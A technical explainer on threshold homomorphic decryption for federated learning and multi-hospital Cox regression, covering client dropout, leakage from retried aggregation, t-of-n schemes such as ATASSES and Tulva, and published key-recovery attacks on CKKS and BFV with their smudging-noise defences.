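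Smaller groups help. The server could divide 100 phones into ten groups of ten, each with its own collective key. At 5% dropout, each group would succeed 60% of the time, so the server would get about 60 of the 100 updates in an average round. But users would have less privacy, because the server sees each group's sum, which would combine only ten updates instead of 100. Google's system already aggregates phones in groups, but for a different reason. In its masking protocol, the server's work grows with the square of the group's size, which limits a group to hundreds of phones.

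### How many phones actually drop out

Google reported in 2019 that an average of 6% to 10% of phones dropped out of a round because of computation errors, network failures or a change in eligibility, such as someone picking up the phone. Huba and colleagues report a dropout rate of up to 10% at Meta.

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* includes a log of about 1.5 million training sessions. In 75% of them the phone delivered its update, in 2% something interrupted it, and in 22% it finished but reported too late. Most of the late reports probably occurred because the server deliberately selected more phones than it needed, although *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the 22% as a sign of how hard phones are to coordinate. If a server selects 130 phones for 100 places, 23% of them are surplus from the start. The phones that reported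 late were still online and could have sent a decryption share.

The 6–10% figure covers the whole round, including local training. Clients could make the collective key only after they have trained, just as Google runs its masking protocol only in the reporting phase. Fewer phones would then drop out between key generation and decryption. But even if only 1% did, a group of 100 would fail in nearly two rounds out of three.

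The formula also assumes that phones drop out independently, but they don't. People in the same time zone tend to plug in and unplug their phones at similar hours, so many phones become eligible or ineligible together. In a mostly American population, Google saw four times as many phones taking part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest. The dropout rate was higher in the daytime, when people use their phones. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), a study of Gboard's query suggestions, found that many of the phones that trained during the American day were in or around India, where it was evening, and had kept a default setting of US English. Less reliable power and networks there contributed to low completion rates.

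Garg and colleagues collected availability figures from several older systems. On average, between 15% and 50% of phones were available, and the number could change fivefold within a day. These figures cover phones that are ready to start, not phones that leave partway, so they don't belong in the formula, but they do show how long a server might wait for a particular phone to come back. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) used a week of records from 136,000 phone users, up to 70% of whom were available for less than ten minutes at a time. A Gboard round of two or three minutes can fit in that time, but a phone that misses its turn may not be available again until the next night.

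Correlated dropouts raise the average success rate of n-of-n decryption. Suppose half the rounds take place at night with 1% dropout and half by day with 9%. The average dropout rate is still 5%, but decryption with 100 clients now succeeds in 18% of rounds instead of 0.6%, because the night rounds succeed 37% of the time. The daytime rounds almost never succeed, so the model learns almost entirely from people whose phones charge at night. Correlation makes t-of-n decryption less reliable, since one network failure can cause all the dropouts the threshold allows.

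### Why the server can't just try again

After a failed decryption, the remaining clients could make a new key without the missing client, encrypt the same updates again and decrypt the smaller sum. The danger is that the server ends up with both the original sum and the smaller one.

In the toy example, clients 1 and 2 start again without client 3, and the server learns that their numbers add up to 3. Then client 3's share, delayed by a slow network, arrives. The server completes the first decryption and gets 6. Subtracting 3 from 6 reveals client 3's number. The same subtraction works on a sum over 100 clients and a sum over 99 of them, however large the updates are.

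Even an honest-but-curious server could do this by keeping a late message. A dishonest server could also receive client 3's share on time and tell the other clients that client 3 has dropped out, which they have no way to check.

Bonawitz and colleagues found the same two dangers in masking protocols, where clients hide their updates by adding random numbers that cancel in the sum. When a client seems to have dropped out, the others help the server work out that client's random numbers so that it can still compute the sum. If the client's upload then arrives late, the server can subtract those numbers and read the update. To prevent this, they add a second layer of masking.

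The difficulty isn't specific to any one protocol. *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) formalizes it with the requirement that a server entitled to the sum over three users must not also learn the sum over two of them. Suppose each user sends only one message. If the server can compute the sum for users 1 and 2 when the third message is missing, it can also do so when the third message arrives, by ignoring it. It would then have both sums. The solution is to add another round of messages. The server first determines whose data has arrived, and the remaining users then send what it needs to compute only that sum.

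Each decryption share works for only one encrypted sum, but for full protection, clients must also refuse to help decrypt a second sum that contains the same update. The group then can't recover from a failed n-of-n decryption, which needs a share from every client, by continuing with fewer clients, so everyone's training in that round is wasted. Reusing the old key to save time is a separate risk, because repeated decryption shares can expose the key.

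Clients could instead train again and submit new updates, but this offers limited protection. Güler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Securing Secure Aggregation* that subtraction still gives a good approximation of a client's update if updates barely change between rounds, which happens when the model is nearly finished training or the server sends out the same model twice. A retry comes close to that condition because the same clients, minus one, train the same model on the same data.

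The server can recover individual updates even if no two groups differ by just one client. Suppose three rounds cover users 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3. With the numbers from the toy example, the sums are 3, 5 and 4. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives 2, which is twice user 1's number. The other users' numbers can be found the same way. So and colleagues prove that if the server picks a fixed fraction of N users at random in each round, it can almost certainly solve for every user's update after N rounds, provided the updates stay the same.

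That condition is a worst case, as they acknowledge. Real updates change between rounds, and every change adds unknowns to the equations. The result matters little for ten million phones, most of which take part once, but is more worrying for a few dozen clients who train together for hundreds of rounds. The proposed defence chooses participants so that any sum the server can isolate by combining rounds covers at least T users. A larger T gives more privacy but leaves fewer users in an average round, which slows training.

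### Three hospitals and no spare key holders

N-of-n decryption is much more practical when the key holders are institutions. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) uses it for Cox regression, a standard method in medicine for estimating how patients' characteristics affect their risk of death over time. The model multiplies a baseline risk by exp(β·x), where x is a list of measurements for one patient and β is the list of coefficients to estimate. A score called the partial log-likelihood measures how well a candidate β explains the order in which the patients died. If each hospital has its own baseline risk, the overall score is the sum of the hospitals' scores, so the server only has to add them.

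The data came from 235 lymphoma patients, 133 of whom had died. Narasimhan divided them by tumour subtype into three simulated sites with 115, 71 and 49 patients, and fitted coefficients for five gene-expression variables. In each round, the server sent every site the same candidate coefficients. Each site computed its score, a single number, on its own unencrypted records and encrypted it with CKKS under a collective key. The server added the three ciphertexts, decrypted the total using a decryption share from every site, and passed it to an ordinary optimisation routine, which picked the next candidate. The final coefficients matched those from the same calculation without encryption to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹².

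A larger analysis narrowed 6,416 gene measurements down to 100, then took 112 rounds to fit. It selected the same 39 measurements as a fit on the pooled data. If each site had a 1% chance of being unreachable in any round, all 112 rounds would run without interruption only about 3% of the time. But an outage would usually just delay the fit, because a hospital server that is down this afternoon will probably be back tomorrow with the same records and the same piece of the key. Repeating the round with all three sites produces the same total, so the server learns nothing by subtracting one total from the other.

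A missing contribution does more harm here than in federated averaging. The sites' scores have their signs reversed, so lower is better, and the three scores add up to about 516.6 when all coefficients are zero. If one site failed to answer for one candidate set of coefficients and the server counted its score as zero, that candidate would look far better than the others, and the fit would go wrong without an error message. Narasimhan's software is therefore designed to abort the round when a site is unreachable.

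The study did not test this. All three sites ran in a single session on one computer, with no network between them, and Narasimhan makes no claims about speed. The study is good evidence that collective decryption can be accurate enough for medical statistics, but not that real hospitals would keep up with the rounds.

A site might also leave for good. In experiments on training across institutions, *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) found that when a site leaves affects how good the model is. The model still worked well for the institution that had left if the others held similar data. The two remaining hospitals might therefore want to continue, and they would need a new key to do so. But if they restarted the Cox regression from the same starting point, the server would receive totals for the same first candidates with and without the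 third hospital. The hospital's patients haven't changed, so subtracting one total from the other would give its score almost exactly.

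## How can the remaining users decrypt the result?

If any two of the three hospitals could decrypt a total, training could continue during an outage at the third, provided that hospital had already uploaded its score. This is called t-of-n decryption, because any t of the n key holders can decrypt. Shamir's secret sharing makes this easy when the secret is a plain number. It is harder with a lattice-based key, because reconstruction can amplify the noise in the decryption shares so much that the message can't be recovered.

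### Two clients out of three

In the earlier toy example, three clients had the secrets 1, 1 and −1, which add up to a collective secret of 1. To let any two of them decrypt, each client splits its own secret using Shamir's method. It draws a random line through the secret and privately gives each client one point on it. The method involves division, and 2 has no inverse modulo 10,000, so the modulus is now the prime number 10,007. With slopes of 2,000, 500 and 800, the numbers are:

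| | For client 1 | For client 2 | For client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From client 1 (secret 1) | 2,001 | 4,001 | 6,001 |
| From client 2 (secret 1) | 501 | 1,001 | 1,501 |
| From client 3 (secret −1) | 799 | 1,599 | 2,399 |
| Total | 3,301 | 6,601 | 9,901 |

Each client keeps only the total of its column, so its storage doesn't grow with the size of the group. The totals also lie on a line whose value at x = 0 is the collective secret, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. All three clients must be present for this exchange.

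Suppose the encrypted sum is again (1686, 4321), and client 3 goes offline after uploading. Client 1 multiplies its total, 3,301, by 4,321 and gets 3,646 modulo 10,007. Client 2 does the same with 6,601 and gets 2,971. Leaving out the noise, these are their decryption shares. The server computes

2 × 3,646 − 2,971 = 4,321

which is what the whole secret would have given. Adding 1,686 makes 6,007, which rounds to 6. Client 3's number is in the sum even though client 3 did not help decrypt it.

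The multipliers 2 and −1 are called Lagrange coefficients. The server computes the coefficient for client i by multiplying together j/(j − i) for every other participant j, so the coefficients depend on which clients take part.

### How a fraction drowns the message

Suppose client 2 is missing instead. The coefficients for clients 1 and 3 are then 3/2 and −1/2. Modulo 10,007, one half is 5,004, because twice 5,004 is 10,008, which leaves a remainder of 1. The coefficients therefore become 5,005 and 5,003, which still give the right answer when the shares are exact. Client 3's share is 2,296, and 5,005 × 3,646 + 5,003 × 2,296 leaves a remainder of 4,321.

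However, real shares contain noise. If client 1 adds 2 to its share and client 3 adds 1, the combined noise is (3 × 2 − 1)/2, or 5/2. That would be tiny in ordinary arithmetic, but modulo 10,007 it is 5,006. The server gets 6,007 + 5,006 = 11,013, which is 1,006 modulo 10,007, and decodes the sum as 1 instead of 6.

The standard fix is to clear the denominators. If both clients pick only even noise, say 4 and 2, the combined noise is (3 × 4 − 2)/2 = 5, and the server gets 6,012, which rounds correctly to 6. With more clients, the noise has to be a multiple of every denominator that could occur. For clients numbered 1 to n, the usual safe factor is (n!)², where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. This factor is about 44 bits long for 10 clients and about 1,050 for 100.

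The coefficients then enlarge the noise further. Chang and Li give the required modulus as proportional to n·(n!)³, which is at least 1,570 bits for 100 clients. They call the bound behind it extremely loose, but even n! alone is 525 bits. A longer modulus makes the key easier to find unless the polynomials also get longer. Under the usual security tables, the modulus can be about 109 bits for a ciphertext with 4,096 coefficients and about 881 bits for one with 32,768, so every ciphertext would have to be very large.

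### Shares that only need adding

One way to avoid fractions is to replace Shamir's method with shares that the server can combine using only the coefficients 0 and 1. If any two of three clients must be able to decrypt, the secret can be split into random pieces a, b and c that add up to it. Client 1 gets b and c, client 2 gets a and c, and client 3 gets a and b. Any two clients together have all three pieces, but a single client lacks one. The server counts each piece once and ignores the duplicate, so the noise is added but not multiplied.

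The drawback is the number of pieces each client must hold. The general version has one piece for every group of t − 1 clients, and everyone outside the group gets it. Each client then holds 126 pieces if decryption requires 6 of 10 clients, and about 5 × 10²⁸ if it requires 51 of 100. Other arrangements need fewer pieces, but Chang and Li still put the average size of a client's key share on the order of n to the power 4.2. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 250 million pieces for 100 clients, each as long as an ordinary key. The method is therefore practical only for very small numbers of clients.

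### Agreeing beforehand on who will decrypt

Another remedy is to apply the coefficients before adding the noise. Suppose clients 1 and 3 know that they will decrypt together. Working modulo 10,007, client 1 multiplies its key share, 3,301, by its coefficient, 5,005, and gets 9,955. Client 3 multiplies 9,901 by 5,003 and gets 53. The results add up to 10,008, which reduces to 1, the collective secret. The two clients now hold the key in the same form as in n-of-n decryption with n equal to 2. Each multiplies its new secret by 4,321 and then adds its noise. With noises of 2 and 1, the server gets 6,010, which rounds to 6.

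This adds only one multiplication per client, and the ciphertexts and decryption shares stay the same size. But the clients must know exactly who will take part before they prepare their shares. If client 3 leaves after client 1 has prepared its share, client 2 cannot replace it, because client 1's share works only with client 3's. Client 1 would have to prepare another share of the same sum, which is unsafe without further precautions.

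The problem with n-of-n decryption thus returns on a smaller scale. Suppose the server names 80 phones that are online, and each has a 1% chance of dropping out before it answers. All 80 will answer in only 45% of attempts, or 92% if the chance is 0.1%. Chang and Li also point out that an attacker could watch for the names and knock one of the chosen clients offline every time, so that no attempt succeeds.

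*Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães et al., 2026) calls a scheme synchronous if the participants must be known before anyone can produce a valid decryption share. In an asynchronous scheme, each key holder computes its share without coordinating with the others, and any t shares decrypt the message, whenever and in whatever order they arrive. Some schemes are also interactive, so the participants must all be online together and exchange at least two rounds of messages. An asynchronous scheme suits phones best, since a phone can send its share and disconnect.

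### Rebuilding the absent client's secret

Asharov and colleagues suggested in 2012 that each client share its secret with the group at the start, so that any majority can recover it. If a client later disappears, the others rebuild its secret and finish the protocol for it. This takes one extra round of messages.

In the toy example, client 3 sent 799 to client 1 and 1,599 to client 2. Those two clients compute 2 × 799 − 1,599 = −1, which is client 3's secret, and can then produce the missing decryption share themselves. The coefficients don't amplify the noise here because they multiply exact numbers, and the noise is added afterwards. To do this for any client that drops out, each client has to store every share it received, not just the total.

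The absent client's secret is then permanently exposed, even if the client lost its connection for only a minute. Chang and Li call this a security vulnerability. Exposed secrets accumulate if the group keeps its key. Suppose 100 clients train together and each has a 5% chance of dropping out in any round. After 14 rounds, about half will have dropped out at least once, so the server would need fewer than 51 colluding clients to complete the key. After 90 rounds, only about one secret would still be hidden. Discarding the key after each round is safer, but then all the clients must take part in a new setup every time.

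### Keeping the coefficients away from the noise

Clients can also arrange their noise so that the coefficients cancel most of it. In the toy example, suppose they create a line with a slope of 700 that passes through the small number 3 at x = 0. Clients 1, 2 and 3 use the line's large values at their positions, 703, 1,403 and 2,103, as their noise. If client 2 drops out, the server is left with noise of only (3 × 703 − 2,103)/2 = 3. Any other pair of clients also leaves 3. To keep the noise secret, the clients build the line together, as they did for the key.

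However, the clients need fresh noise for every number they decrypt. For a model with a million weights, each client would have to send every other client a vector of a million numbers. In a group of 1,000, that is 999 million numbers per client for a single decryption.

Chang and Li designed ATASSES to avoid this traffic. Clients encrypt their decryption shares a second time, under temporary keys, so that the server can apply the coefficients while the shares are still encrypted. Each client computes its decryption share b_i without noise and separately picks a small noise n_i. It encrypts the two under different temporary keys and sends both ciphertexts to the server. It also splits the two keys among the other clients using Shamir's method.

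Once enough ciphertexts have arrived, the server knows who took part and can work out the coefficients L_i. It then combines the ciphertexts into one that contains

(sum of all L_i·b_i) + (sum of all n_i)

The first sum is the value needed for decryption. The second is small because the noise was never multiplied by the coefficients. To read the result, the server needs one key, formed by combining the temporary keys with the same coefficients. The server sends the coefficients to the clients, and each client uses them to combine the key shares it holds. Any t replies are enough to rebuild the key. This key decrypts only the combined ciphertext, not the individual ones.

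The clients who reply in this second step can be different from those who sent the ciphertexts, so a phone that drops out in between does not prevent decryption. The temporary ciphertexts also contain small errors, and the coefficients do multiply these. Chang and Li allow for this by making the modulus of the temporary encryption a little more than twice as long, in bits, as that of the original ciphertext. Adding clients lengthens this modulus only slightly.

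This method needs less communication and computation because clients share keys, which have a fixed length, instead of noise, which is as long as the result. With 1,000 clients, a million weights and a temporary key of 4,096 numbers, each client sends about 8 million numbers of key shares to the other clients and about 2 million numbers of ciphertext to the server. That is about 10 million numbers in total, compared with 999 million when clients share noise, although each number is somewhat longer with shared keys. For n clients and a result of length K, computation grows as n² + nK instead of n²K, and each client's communication grows as n + K instead of nK.

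In tests with 1,000 parties, ATASSES ran 3.83 to 15.4 times as fast as the shared-noise method. Most of that range probably comes from the length of the result being decrypted, which varied from 5 to 20 times the length of the key. With small groups, the two methods were about equally fast. Chang and Li note that ATASSES may lose its advantage when the result is shorter than the key. They left out the synchronous method, which has an unfair advantage because its participants are known beforehand.

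The tests ran on one laptop, with communication times calculated for a 4G connection of 98 megabits per second. The numbers to be decrypted were modulo 65,537, far smaller than a real ciphertext modulus, and the noise could be as large as 65,536. Noise of that size would hide any message in this range, so the tests measure how fast the steps are but not how a complete decryption would perform.

Chang and Li describe their setting as asynchronous, but ATASSES does not meet Cini and colleagues' stricter definition because enough clients have to be online for a second exchange.

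### Choosing better positions than 1, 2, 3

The fractions in the coefficients come from dividing by differences between the clients' positions, such as 3 − 1. Shamir's method doesn't require the positions to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lattice schemes calculate with polynomials, so they can use powers of the variable X, which are better positions. In these schemes X behaves like a root of unity, a number that gives 1 when multiplied by itself enough times. Roots of unity are evenly spaced around a circle, and the products of their differences are unusually simple.

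For example, if four clients are at positions 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1, and the client at −i is missing, the coefficients for the other three are (1 − i)/4, 1/2 and (1 + i)/4. Multiplying by 4 clears the fractions and leaves 1 − i, 2 and 1 + i, which are all small. The factor is 4 whichever client is missing, whereas the usual factor for positions 1 to 4 is (4!)², or 576.

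In general, with K positions around the circle, and ignoring factors that don't change its size, a client's coefficient is 1/K times the product of the differences between its position and those of the absent clients, so its only denominator is K. If few clients are absent, the product is short and the coefficient stays small; if few are present, a similar calculation over the present clients keeps it manageable. The size of the coefficients therefore depends on the smaller of t and K − t.

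#### How Tulva decrypts

Cini and colleagues built these positions into Tulva, an asynchronous scheme that adds t-of-n decryption to existing fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) software. The positions come from Pilvi, a threshold scheme for ordinary encryption that three of the same researchers published in 2025. For 512 key holders, Tulva needs a modulus of about 368 bits, whereas with positions 1 to 512, the factor (512!)² alone would take up about 7,750 bits.

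In Tulva, a trusted dealer creates the FHE key and a second, independent key. The dealer publishes the FHE key encrypted under the second key, then gives each holder a Shamir share of the second key rather than of the FHE key. An untrusted server can use the published encryption to convert an FHE ciphertext into a ciphertext of the same message under the second key, because this conversion, called key switching, requires no secrets.

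Each holder multiplies its share by one part of the converted ciphertext, adds noise, rounds off the lowest bits to save bandwidth and sends the result as a decryption share. Anyone who collects t decryption shares can apply the coefficients to them and round to get the message. The holders do not need to know who else will respond, and each sends data only once.

Tulva also attaches a random tag to every ciphertext. Cini and colleagues use the tag to prove that the scheme stays secure when an attacker sees some decryption shares of a message but too few to decrypt it. They know of no earlier security definition for threshold FHE that covers this case, which can arise when users drop out. For example, if decryption requires 16 shares and only 10 arrive, the server still has those 10.

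#### How fast it is

Cini and colleagues tested Tulva with TFHE, an encryption scheme for small numbers that is quick to bootstrap. Each encrypted value was a 4-bit number. They ran everything on one rented Amazon server, a c7a.32xlarge with 128 virtual AMD EPYC processors and 256 gigabytes of memory.

| Holders needed | Values decrypted | Public conversion | One holder's share | Combining the shares |
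|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 512 | 1 | 0.47 s | 3.68 ms | 0.53 ms |
| 16 of 512 | 2,048 | 303 s | 1.10 ms | 0.88 ms |
| 64 of 128 | 1 | 0.36 s | 2.80 ms | 0.22 ms |
| 64 of 128 | 2,048 | 259 s | 1.25 ms | 1.50 ms |

The steps that involve secrets take a few milliseconds. The public conversion takes far longer because it refreshes and repacks the TFHE ciphertexts. It takes 303 seconds for 2,048 values, so a million values would take about 41 hours on the same machine, and a model weight usually needs more than 4 bits. The conversion is fast enough for the confidential blockchain contracts that Tulva mainly targets, which reveal only a few values at a time, but too slow for decrypting a model in every round. BFV ciphertexts can sometimes skip the conversion because they already have nearly the right form, but they would still need a modulus large enough to leave room for the added noise.

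Cini and colleagues also compared Tulva with an interactive scheme by Zyskind and colleagues, in which all the holders must take part. With 16 holders and a network delay of 1 millisecond, Tulva's secret steps took 1.69 milliseconds, compared with 24.23 for the other scheme. With a delay of 10 milliseconds, they took 10.69 milliseconds, compared with 56.98. These times exclude Tulva's conversion, which took about 160 milliseconds in this comparison, and the other scheme's preparation. Unlike Tulva, the other scheme can prepare before the ciphertext exists.

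Tulva does not yet work with ordinary CKKS, the scheme most used for machine learning, because it relies on rounding to remove the noise, a step that CKKS skips. Cini and colleagues leave the risk from the remaining noise to future work, although bootstrapping could make Tulva work with a discrete variant of CKKS, which encodes exact values. This limitation matters less for adding up updates, where BFV is enough, than for training on encrypted data, where fractions and long calculations make CKKS attractive.

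### Who deals out the key?

Tulva's dealer knows every secret in the system, so the server can't be the dealer. A group of hospitals might agree on an outside organisation to create the keys once and then delete its copies. If phones need a new key every round, their users would have to trust such an organisation each time. Generating the keys took up to 36 seconds in the tests, though Cini and colleagues had not tried to speed up this step.

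Like the earlier example with three clients, ATASSES needs no dealer, because each client deals out only its own part of the secret. This requires every client to send a private message to every other client, which comes to 9,900 messages for a group of 100. Chang and Li assume that all parties stay online throughout this setup.

Tulva's dealer has a more complicated job. To do it themselves, the clients would have to jointly create the FHE key and then encrypt it under the second key, including a random error that no client knows. General-purpose multi-party computation can do this in principle, but Cini and colleagues have not designed an efficient protocol for it.

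The remedies differ mainly in what they demand of the clients:

| Method | Messages from a client per decryption | Participants known beforehand? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing denominators | 1 | No | A huge modulus |
| Coefficients of 0 and 1 | 1 | No | Too many key pieces |
| Coefficients before noise | 1 | Yes | One departure spoils the attempt |
| Rebuilding a lost secret | 2 if someone drops out | No | Exposes the absent client's secret |
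| Shared noise | 2 | No | Noise as long as the result for every other client |
| ATASSES | 2 | No | A second exchange, with new temporary keys each time |
| Tulva | 1 | No | A trusted dealer, and no ordinary CKKS |

The count leaves out the messages that set up the key.

### How many clients should it take?

The threshold has to be higher than the number of clients who might collude with the server, but no higher than the number who can be expected to stay.

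The threshold t must also account for a dishonest server, which could ask different groups of clients to decrypt two overlapping sums. An honest client will help decrypt only one of them, so any client that helps with both must be colluding with the server. Any two groups of t clients out of n have at least 2t − n members in common, so the server needs at least that many colluders to decrypt both sums.

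Suppose a round has 100 phones, each with an independent 10% chance of dropping out before decryption. A 10% dropout rate is the upper end of what Google and Meta reported.

| Threshold t | Rounds that finish | Colluders needed to rebuild the key | Colluders needed to decrypt two sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 6% | 95 | 90 |
| 90 | 58% | 90 | 80 |
| 85 | 96% | 85 | 70 |
| 80 | 99.9% | 80 | 60 |
| 67 | Nearly all | 67 | 34 |
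| 51 | Nearly all | 51 | 2 |

Setting t at 90, the average number of phones that stay, would be too high because four rounds in ten would fail. At 85, about 120 of the 3,000 rounds that Google used for its keyboard model would fail, and at 80 only two or three would. Lowering t to 51 would barely improve reliability further, and it would let a dishonest server succeed with just two phones.

Phones don't drop out independently, which is a reason to set the threshold below 80. Suppose the dropout rate is 2% in half the rounds and 18% in the other half, so the average is still 10%. With a threshold of 80, about a quarter of the rounds with 18% dropout fail. With a threshold of 67, nearly all of them succeed, and the server still needs 34 colluders to decrypt two sums. A threshold of about two-thirds of the group is therefore reasonable for phones. This assumes that the server doesn't choose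 the phones for each round, because it could then fill most of the places with its own.

Tulva's best-known setting, in which any 16 of 512 key holders can decrypt, is poorly suited to this task because a server that enrolled 16 phones of its own, about 3% of the group, could read everyone's updates. The same parameters allow thresholds from 496 to 512, but those tolerate at most 16 absences. At the 6% dropout rate that Google reported, about 31 phones would be missing. For groups of up to 128 key holders, Tulva supports any threshold, including 67 of 100.

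Choosing a threshold is easier for the three hospitals. Even if all three must decrypt, two that collude can work out the third's score from the total. Lowering the threshold to two gives them no new information, and it lets training continue if one hospital goes offline after uploading. The risk is that a dishonest server would need only one colluding hospital to get two different totals decrypted.

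## Why must decryption shares carry extra noise?

Clients add noise to their decryption shares partly to protect their own secrets, because the server could recover a client's secret by dividing a noiseless share by the public c1. Noise as small as that in an ordinary ciphertext would be enough to prevent this. Clients have to add far more because the shares add up to the decrypted total before rounding, and that unrounded total can reveal the collective key to the server.

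### From one result to the whole key

In the first toy example, the modulus was 1,000, the secret key was 17 and the encrypted sum was (562, 67). It decrypted to 701, which is 100 times the answer, 7, plus a noise of 1. Suppose the key holder tells the server that the result is 7.01. The server has the ciphertext, so it can subtract 562 from 701 and learn that 67 times the key leaves a remainder of 139 when divided by 1,000. It then multiplies 139 by 403, which cancels the 67 because 67 × 403 = 27,001, which leaves a remainder of 1. The product is 56,017, which leaves a remainder of 17, the secret key.

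The server didn't need to know either client's message. If the key holder had rounded the result to 7, the server would have started from 700, and the same steps would have given 614. It could also try 699 and 701, but a real ciphertext contains thousands of noise values, and the server would have to guess all of them at once.

Li and Micciancio (2021) published this attack in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*. If the key is a list of n numbers, each decrypted value gives one linear equation in those numbers, and n equations usually determine the key. Schemes built on polynomials are easier to attack, because one ciphertext gives thousands of equations and is often enough to find the key.

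CKKS is vulnerable because it returns its results with the noise included. Li and Micciancio attacked four major libraries: HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE. In one experiment they computed the variance of 32,768 encrypted numbers. At most settings they recovered the key in all 100 runs, and an attack took only seconds. The attack failed at a few extreme settings, where floating-point errors had altered the last digits of the result, so more accurate software tended to be easier to break.

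### A security test that includes decryptions

The libraries had implemented CKKS correctly, and CKKS met the usual standard for encryption, IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). Under this standard, an attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one and has to guess which it is. A scheme passes if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than chance. But the standard doesn't cover attackers who see decrypted results, as the server in federated learning usually does every round.

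Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter test, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. The attacker chooses pairs of messages and receives encryptions of either all the first messages or all the second ones. It also chooses what to compute on the ciphertexts, and can ask for the decrypted result if both sets of messages would give the same answer. It can't alter ciphertexts or create its own. An exact scheme should pass whenever it passes the ordinary test, because the attacker could have worked out the answer from the messages. CKKS fails because its decrypted answer includes noise that the attacker couldn't have worked out.

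OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a case very close to federated learning, in which several data owners encrypt their data under a common public key and receive a model trained on all of it. One owner may be able to recover the secret key from the model and decrypt the others' data.

The two main defences are rounding the result and adding fresh noise before releasing it. PALISADE's developers added Gaussian noise in version 1.10.6, before the attack became public. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) responded to an early version of the attack paper and introduced an extension of the HEAAN library. In 2022 Li, Micciancio and two colleagues proved that CKKS is secure if the added noise is large enough, as Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024) note.

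### How exact schemes leak through their errors

For about three years, cryptographers believed that exact schemes such as BFV were safe from this attack. In 2024, Cheon, Choe and colleagues showed that these schemes were vulnerable. So did Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, whose paper *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* explains how an attacker can measure the noise by making decryption fail.

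In the toy scheme, (864, 67) is an encryption of 0 with a noise of 3. The attacker doesn't know the noise, but it can add the ciphertext to itself. Sixteen copies have a noise of 48 and still decrypt to 0, while 17 copies have a noise of 51, which rounds up to 1. The noise is therefore between 50/17 (about 2.9) and 50/16 (about 3.1), so it must be 3. Subtracting 864 from 3 gives 139 modulo 1,000, which leads to the key as before.

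The attacker doubles the number of copies until decryption fails, then narrows the range to find the breaking point. If the messages are only 0 or 1, this reveals the size of the noise but not its sign. The attacker can then add multiples of two ciphertexts to learn whether their noises have the same sign. Once it has enough ciphertexts whose noises do, it solves the equations twice, once for each sign, and tests which key works.

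Checri and colleagues recovered keys from several libraries at settings estimated to provide at least 128 bits of security. BGV, listed in the table, is closely related to BFV.

| Library | Scheme | Decryptions requested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | BFV | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| SEAL | BGV | 661,647 | 52 s |
| OpenFHE | BFV | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| Lattigo | BFV | 326,947 | 1 min 25 s |
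| TFHElib | TFHE | 146,072 | 0.2 s |
| HElib | BGV | – | Attack failed |

HElib already kept a running upper bound on each ciphertext's noise, and its decryption function returned nothing if that bound was too high. Checri and colleagues caution that an attacker might still narrow down the possible noise values.

In federated learning, this attack would come from a malicious server that sends out sums of its own choosing. An honest-but-curious server adds each update once, so the noise stays well below the limit and decryption doesn't fail.

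Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) point out that when a single party holds the key, choosing parameters that make failures extremely unlikely stops the known attacks. However, Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* explains that tolerating occasional errors makes computation faster and saves memory.

### Joint decryption reveals the noise directly

Rounding gives much less protection when clients decrypt together, because the server adds up their shares before rounding. In the toy example with three clients, the encrypted sum was (1686, 4321), and the noiseless shares brought the total to 6,007. Before rounding this to 6, the server can subtract 1,686 to get 4,321, which is the collective secret times 4,321, so the secret is 1. In this setting, BFV is as exposed as CKKS, and the server doesn't have to cause any errors.

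Extra noise in the shares, called smudging noise, hides this value only if there is enough of it. Checri and colleagues tested joint decryption in Lattigo, the library that grew out of work by Mouchet and colleagues. Versions up to 4 allowed clients to add no smudging noise. In version 5, the default noise had a standard deviation of 3.2, the same as the errors in ordinary encryption. With five clients, recovering the key took 18 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 40 seconds for a single key holder.

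A slower version of the attack still worked at the standard deviation suggested in Lattigo's examples, 2³⁰, or about a billion. It relied on finding ciphertexts that happened to have zero noise. An attacker can recognise these because adding more copies never increases their noise.

The noise inside a ciphertext is sensitive because part of it is the secret key multiplied by a small random number. A modest amount of smudging noise hides this only partly, and an attacker who sees many decryptions can average the smudging noise out. Clients need to add enough of it to make the original noise practically undetectable.

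Suppose the ciphertext noise is either 0 or 7, and a client adds a random whole number from 1 to 100. Each total from 8 to 100 is equally likely in both cases. Only the other totals reveal which noise was present, and they occur 7% of the time. If the random number ranged up to a million, the noise would be revealed seven times in a million.

Checri and colleagues recommend Gaussian smudging noise whose variance is 2^λ times that of the ciphertext noise, where λ is the desired security level in bits. Variance is the square of the noise's typical size, so the smudging noise is typically 2^(λ/2) times as large as the ciphertext noise. For the usual λ of 128, that is a factor of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, which makes the noise 64 bits longer.

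### What 64 more bits do to a ciphertext

The modulus has to leave room for all this noise. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues calculate how much when L clients add their updates under a collective key. Let n be the number of coefficients in each polynomial and B the largest error allowed in encryption, typically 19.2. The noise in the encrypted sum is then at most

L·B·(2nL + 1)

and the smudging noise from all L clients multiplies this by about L·2^(λ/2).

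With 32 clients and 8,192 coefficients, the sum has up to about 28 bits of noise. Smudging adds 64 bits for security and another 5 because 32 clients each contribute, so the total is 97. The BFV modulus must also have room for the answer, so a 20-bit answer requires a modulus of about 118 bits, compared with 49 without smudging. A ciphertext has two components, so each 20-bit value takes up 236 bits instead of 98.

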